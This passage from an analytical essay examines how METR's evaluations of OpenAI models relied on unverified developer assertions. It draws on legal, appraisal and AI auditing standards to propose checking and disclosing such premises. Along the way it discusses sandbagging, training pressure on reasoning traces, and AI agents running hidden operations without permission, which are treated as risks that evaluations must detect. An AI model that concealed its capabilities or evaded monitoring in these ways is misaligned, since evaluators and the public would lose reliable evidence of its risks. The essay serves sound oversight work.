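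METR's broader conclusion has more support than its numbers alone can provide. In June METR did not believe that GPT-5.6 Sol would enable fully automated AI research, which fits its November judgment that such a model was unlikely within six months. But METR based the June assessment largely on OpenAI's benchmark scores and the long-term trend, so the assessment is only partly independent of the forecast it appears to confirm. In the June post, METR did not mention the expired forecast, offer a new one, or return to the question of rogue replication.

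## Which premises should be checked, and how should the rest be stated?

Lawyers and property appraisers also give opinions that depend on facts they did not establish themselves. Their professions have rules about which facts they may assume and how they must disclose those assumptions to the reader.

### What lawyers may assume

When an American company registers shares for sale to the public, it must file a lawyer's opinion that the shares will be legally issued. In *Legality and Tax Opinions in Registered Offerings* (Staff Legal Bulletin No. 19, 2011), staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates such sales, object to assumptions that are too broad or that "assume away" the issue. They also object to assuming material facts underlying the opinion, or facts that anyone could readily find out. For example, a lawyer should not assume that the company legally exists,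 has enough authorised shares, or is not bankrupt.

The staff do let lawyers assume that signatures are genuine and that the company's officers and employees are correct on questions of fact. A lawyer may therefore rely on the company for some facts, but not for those central to the opinion. The staff's views are not binding, but the staff may ask a lawyer to justify an unusual assumption.

The staff's guidance on tax opinions is stricter about assuming the answer. If investors' taxes depend on whether a business counts as a partnership, an adviser may not write "assuming the registrant is a partnership" and then describe how the law taxes partnerships, because investors need to know whether this business is one. An adviser who can't reach a conclusion on an important tax question should say so, explain why, and discuss the possible outcomes and their risks to investors.

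METR's broad assumption that nothing in GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's training had made the results misleading would probably fail this test. OpenAI's narrower assertion was that it put no direct training pressure on the reasoning traces. A lawyer might accept an officer's word on that kind of fact, but this one is material to METR's conclusion about sandbagging, so the SEC's staff might expect a lawyer in METR's position to look for better evidence.

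A lawyer may also assume something that another lawyer has taken responsibility for. If a company issuing debt comes from a jurisdiction its main lawyer doesn't know well, a local lawyer can give an opinion that the company validly exists. The main lawyer may then assume this, and the company files both opinions. An AI evaluator could similarly rely on a statement about a model's training, signed by an auditor who had seen the records.

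Some assumptions are allowed only until a deadline. A company may register securities long before it sells them, and its lawyer's opinion may then rely on assumptions about steps the company has not yet taken. The company must file an updated opinion without those assumptions by the time the sale closes. METR set no such deadline for replacing OpenAI's assertions with evidence.

### What appraisers must disclose

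A critical premise is almost the same as an "extraordinary assumption" in the Uniform Standards of Professional Appraisal Practice, which American property appraisers work under. The CE Shop, which trains property professionals, quotes the standards' definition: an assumption about a specific assignment which, if false, "could alter the appraiser's opinions or conclusions".

*Disclosure Example*, from another training company, McKissock, describes an appraiser who values a house before a structural engineer has inspected the foundation. Since the appraiser doesn't know whether the house is structurally sound, he may assume that it is. But he must state the assumption clearly and conspicuously, and add that it might have affected his valuation.

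METR's note under its table for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max does the first part of this, though not very conspicuously. To follow the appraisers' rule, METR would also have needed to say, preferably beside its conclusion, that it had assumed OpenAI's assertions were true and that this assumption might have affected the result.

Financial auditors likewise ask a company's managers to sign a letter confirming what they have told the auditors, but this letter only supplements other evidence.

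### Where the comparison fails

AI evaluators have no licence comparable to the ones that lawyers and appraisers need and can lose. People harmed by the mistakes of lawyers or appraisers can also sometimes sue them. The SEC's staff do not let a lawyer write that an opinion is only for the company, because investors are entitled to rely on it. They also won't speed up a company's registration unless its lawyer says that the securities will be legally issued.

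The difference in access matters most for rules about what may be assumed. A lawyer can confirm that a company legally exists by obtaining its certificate of incorporation, but METR had no way to look up how OpenAI had trained its model. Under a strict ban on assuming material facts, METR could have said little about sandbagging, and readers would have lost the useful evidence it did have.

Evaluators can still follow both the rule against assuming the answer and the appraisers' rule on disclosure. The rule about facts that are easy to find out applies better to the developer. OpenAI could have checked its own training records, so it is reasonable to expect OpenAI to do so before answering and to state what it checked.

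### What AI standards ask for

Developers can sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to help show that they comply with the AI Act. A developer that signs must justify accepting a model's risks and describe the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. METR's table did not include such conditions, but the Code does not require outside evaluators to provide them.

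*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities. Under this standard, a report should give the exact version of the model tested, the safeguards active during the test, and the results that would rule a dangerous capability in or out. It should also give "falsification" conditions, which are findings that would show its conclusions to be wrong, and state whether the writers registered these conditions in advance. The report should also state how long people had to interpret the results before release.

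These items would have helped readers of METR's reports, where checkpoints changed during testing and nobody had defined a break in the trend. But STREAM's summary checklist has no question about which facts the writers took from a developer without checking. McCaslin and colleagues also say that STREAM covers the quality of reporting, not of the tests, so a report could meet every item and still describe a poor test.

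The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard covers the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluations, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2025). METR's staff contributed to the standard. AEF-1 requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence, and prohibits payment that depends on the result. SecureBio follows practices that expand on AEF-1 in all its model assessments. These provisions help readers decide whether to trust an evaluator, but even an entirely independent evaluator may have only the developer's word about training.

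METR published *What should companies share about risks from frontier AI models?* in June 2025, about six weeks before its evaluation of GPT-5. It now has a more specific proposal for how developers could work with it to produce and share evidence. Part of the proposal covers how to analyse whether training may suppress evidence of worse misalignment. In November 2025, METR relied on what OpenAI told it about that question.

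### Levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) makes the most detailed proposal. It defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), and at each higher level the auditor sees more and assumes less. Miles Brundage, the former OpenAI researcher who criticised the testing of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, now works at AVERI, an institute that promotes the auditing of AI companies. His many co-authors include staff of METR and Apollo Research, who know the work well but whose organisations might gain from more auditing.

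| Level | Typical work | What the auditor still takes on trust | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months, with query access and written statements from the company | Most of what the company says | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months, with samples of training logs, records of computing use and staff interviews | That the samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | $1 million or more |
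| AAL-3, high | Several years, with full access to models and authority to examine anything | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous, with checks on hardware and unannounced inspections | That nobody has found a completely new way to evade the checks | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues are very uncertain about these costs. In January 2026 they considered AAL-1 achievable, expected AAL-2 to become feasible by the middle of the year with enough investment, and thought the two highest levels would take longer. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for advanced AI generally and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

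METR's evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max resembles AAL-1, though it lasted only two weeks. An auditor at this level can find dangerous abilities that show up in standard tests but can't detect intentional concealment.

Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to state the assumptions behind every finding, and want the finding to lapse when an important assumption no longer holds. An auditor would record the model version, safety settings and release method the finding applies to, and define which changes would require a new assessment. But experts don't yet agree on how large a change to a model should require one.

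### Which premises to check first

As the earlier arithmetic showed, an evaluator should first check the premises that could reverse its conclusion. Among these, it makes sense to begin with those it could settle with a little access. By that standard, two of OpenAI's assertions about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max deserved checking first.

One premise was that OpenAI had put no direct training pressure on the reasoning traces. If this is false, METR's 81 transcripts are weak evidence, and the disclosures by Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026 showed that developers can apply such pressure by accident. The samples of training logs that an auditor receives at AAL-2 could include what the graders saw. Someone could then read 100 examples, as Redwood Research suggested, probably within a day. This would miss a rare error but almost certainly reveal one affecting 8% of samples.

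The other premise was that OpenAI had shared any tools known to improve performance drastically, since an undisclosed tool could have raised METR's projection above its ceiling. METR could have interviewed the engineers who ran OpenAI's internal tests, then repeated some of those tests with the engineers' own tools. Both methods belong to AAL-2. Interviews alone would take less work, and even two or three would reduce the chance that the answer depended on one badly informed employee.

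OpenAI's assertion that the model's measured capabilities fitted the growth in training compute was also important, but it is harder to check. An auditor at AAL-2 could use records of how the company allocated its computing power to confirm OpenAI's figures, but could not rule out a large training run missing from those records. Ruling that out would require systematically accounting for all the company's computing power, which Brundage and colleagues describe as technically challenging. At lower levels, they expect auditors to take claims about computing use on trust.

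Nobody could realistically verify that OpenAI knew of nothing that directly contradicted METR's core results. Even a thorough search of the company's messages might miss something an employee had noticed but never written down. METR would have learned more by asking a narrower question instead, such as which tests of long tasks OpenAI had run on the model and what the model's highest scores were. OpenAI could answer that from its records, and a later auditor could check the answer against those records.

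### A fuller entry for an unchecked premise

Many premises will stay unchecked, so their wording matters. The professional rules and AI standards suggest eight things to record about each critical one:

- the developer's exact words, so that readers can see any qualifications;
- the source, and the person responsible for the statement;
- the date, and the checkpoint it describes;
- whether the evaluator verified it, corroborated it or only heard it;
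- the conclusion that depends on it;
- what the evaluator would conclude if it were false;
- the date or event after which readers should stop relying on it;
- who must tell whom if it proves false or stops being true.

The table applies this form to OpenAI's assertion about tools, using the public record. Most of the information comes from METR.

| Field | What the public record contains | Can it fill the field? |
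|---|---|---|
| Exact wording | METR's summary that OpenAI had shared any techniques or tools "known to drastically improve performance" | **No.** OpenAI's own words are not public |
| Source and responsible person | OpenAI | **In part.** METR names no person or team |
| Date and checkpoint | November 2025, about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | **In part.** METR dates only the "most critical" answers, to 10 November, and does not say whether this was one of them or which checkpoint it described |
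| Checking status | Not independently verified; METR's tests of two other scaffolds give weak corroboration | Yes |
| Conclusion that depends on it | The time horizon is about 2 hours 42 minutes, so the worst case for April 2026 stays below 20 hours | Yes, though readers have to connect the steps |
| Conclusion if false | Nothing specific to this assertion | **No** |
| Expiry | METR's forecast covered six months, but the assertion has no end date | **No** |
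| Duty to notify | No published duty | **No** |

Only two of the eight fields are complete. METR could also have stated what happens to its conclusion if the assumption is false and when the assumption expires. Both concern METR's own reasoning, so filling them in would have revealed nothing about OpenAI's technology. For example, METR could have written that its forecast would no longer hold if an undisclosed tool raised the time horizon by 50%, and that it would ask OpenAI again when the next model came out.

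METR could also have used the information on record to improve the wording. By simple scaling, excluding the faulty tasks would raise its worst case for April to about 17 hours, and a further increase of only about 16% would bring it to 20 hours. METR could therefore have asked about any tool, or combination of tools, that raised the time horizon by more than 15%.

Even with a precise threshold, OpenAI might not have been able to measure a 15% difference reliably. METR's own estimate for the model was very uncertain. Comparing two tools on the same tasks would remove some of this uncertainty, but a small difference could still be due to chance. OpenAI could have avoided the problem by listing the tools its staff used for long tasks and any improvements it had measured. METR could then have decided which ones mattered.

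Naming an employee in the second field would give that person a reason to check the answer. Brundage and colleagues report that requiring lead auditors to sign their findings has improved results in financial auditing. This is only indirect evidence for developers, because auditors sign opinions about other companies, while the employee would be signing a statement about their own. Legal sanctions for false statements would give the employee another reason to be careful.

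Dates matter especially when evaluators reuse a questionnaire, as METR did for GPT-5.6 Sol. With a date and checkpoint beside each answer, METR could see which ones OpenAI had reconsidered for the new model and which it had carried over.

The duty to notify would work best as part of the agreement between the developer and the evaluator. The agreement could require the developer to report a false answer within, say, two weeks, and the evaluator to add a dated note to its published report. OpenAI has already published excerpts from its agreements with outside testers, so it could publish such a clause too.

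### What fuller entries would cost

Confidentiality is the most obvious obstacle. OpenAI's exact words about its tools might reveal how they work, and naming an employee could expose them to harassment. The evaluator could keep the exact wording and the name on file privately, and publish a summary that gives the employee's role. Readers would then know that someone was responsible, and a regulator or auditor could later compare the summary with the original.

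McCaslin and colleagues suggest another way to handle details that could help someone misuse a model. The developer leaves them out of its public report but gives them to an independent third party, such as a government institute, and includes a statement from that party in the report. An evaluator could use the same method for commercial secrets. Readers would still not see the evidence, but they would have the opinion of someone who had seen it.

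Developers have some reason to worry about sharing secrets even with a careful evaluator. In August 2026, METR disclosed two security incidents from earlier in the year. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, and in the other, attackers systematically probed METR's public systems. METR believed the attackers had reached no sensitive information. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors read the most sensitive material on company premises or on monitored devices. They also describe a trial where Anthropic and AISI used secure hardware to protect both the model and the tests from the other side, though so far only with small systems not in commercial use.

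Evaluators also have limited time. Completing eight fields for each of nine assertions would have meant filling in 72 items in the four days METR had before it shared its draft on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. People at a discussion reported by AISI said that evaluators have to set priorities because their money, staff and time are limited. They thought report templates could be useful but were unsure how flexible these should be, given the variety of evaluations.

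The appraisers' rule sets a sensible limit because it covers only assumptions that could alter the result. An evaluator could write full entries for the three or four most important premises and one line for each of the others. METR knew why it was asking OpenAI its question, so it could have drafted most of an entry before receiving the answer. If it could not think of a conclusion that a false answer would change, it could have dropped the question.

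Money may be a smaller problem for METR than for other evaluators. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, and Brundage and colleagues estimate that an AAL-2 audit costs $1 million or more. But each additional audit uses donated money. Smaller evaluators might have to charge the companies they assess, which would make them less independent.

A developer can also decline to answer, and more demanding questions make this more likely, particularly if the company's lawyers see a legal risk in every precise statement. Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to follow financial auditing and draw an adverse inference when a company refuses access without adequate justification, meaning that the refusal counts against the company. They also want a fair way to settle disputes about whether a refusal was justified.

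An adverse inference could be too harsh if the developer had a genuine secret to protect, and an evaluator that depends on voluntary access may hesitate to draw one. The SEC's approach to unanswered tax questions is easier to apply. The evaluator would publish the question, report that the developer declined to answer, and explain how the risk depends on the answer. It need not accuse the developer of hiding anything, but it should not assume the more reassuring answer.

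### Access instead of assumptions

An evaluator can also rely on fewer premises if it examines more of the evidence itself. In its Frontier Risk Report, METR assessed how far AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could run a hidden operation without permission. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that broad analysis and deep access let METR set an upper limit on this risk "without the caveats needed by previous projects".

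METR did not specify which caveats it had dropped, but the access made some earlier assumptions unnecessary. For example, METR could study the companies' most capable internal models directly instead of guessing how far ahead they were. The assessment ran from 16 February to 16 March 2026, so readers knew when METR's evidence ended.

Deep access shortened METR's list of premises, but METR still relied on the companies for some of them, including a statement that they had not intentionally trained their models' reasoning to look legible. An accident like the one Anthropic disclosed would not make such a statement false, because the statement covers only intentional training. METR also used information from the companies about their monitoring systems.

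METR stated that, except where its report noted otherwise, the companies had removed no information that was important to the report's conclusions. This shows readers that METR considered whether each omission mattered, which a general reference to confidential material would not show. Similar statements would be useful in other reports.

Repeating an assessment also helps catch assumptions that have expired. METR ran a second exercise from August to October 2026 and argues that regular assessments of a whole company are more promising for misalignment than assessments of single models at release. An evaluator that returns every few months can ask which earlier answers have changed and see whether the developer has started to qualify an answer it once gave without reservation.

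In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to host embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company, and OpenAI pledged to do the same. METR had tried a limited version in March, when one of its staff spent three weeks working inside Anthropic with access to internal systems. Under a wider arrangement, an evaluator could compare a questionnaire answer with the company's records and ask the relevant engineers about any difference.

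How many premises evaluators can check instead of assuming depends on what they are allowed to see. If they can read samples of the graders' inputs, they could check a statement about reasoning traces directly. Evaluators with access only to finished models and selected staff would still need the developer's written answer, which they should publish as an assumption.
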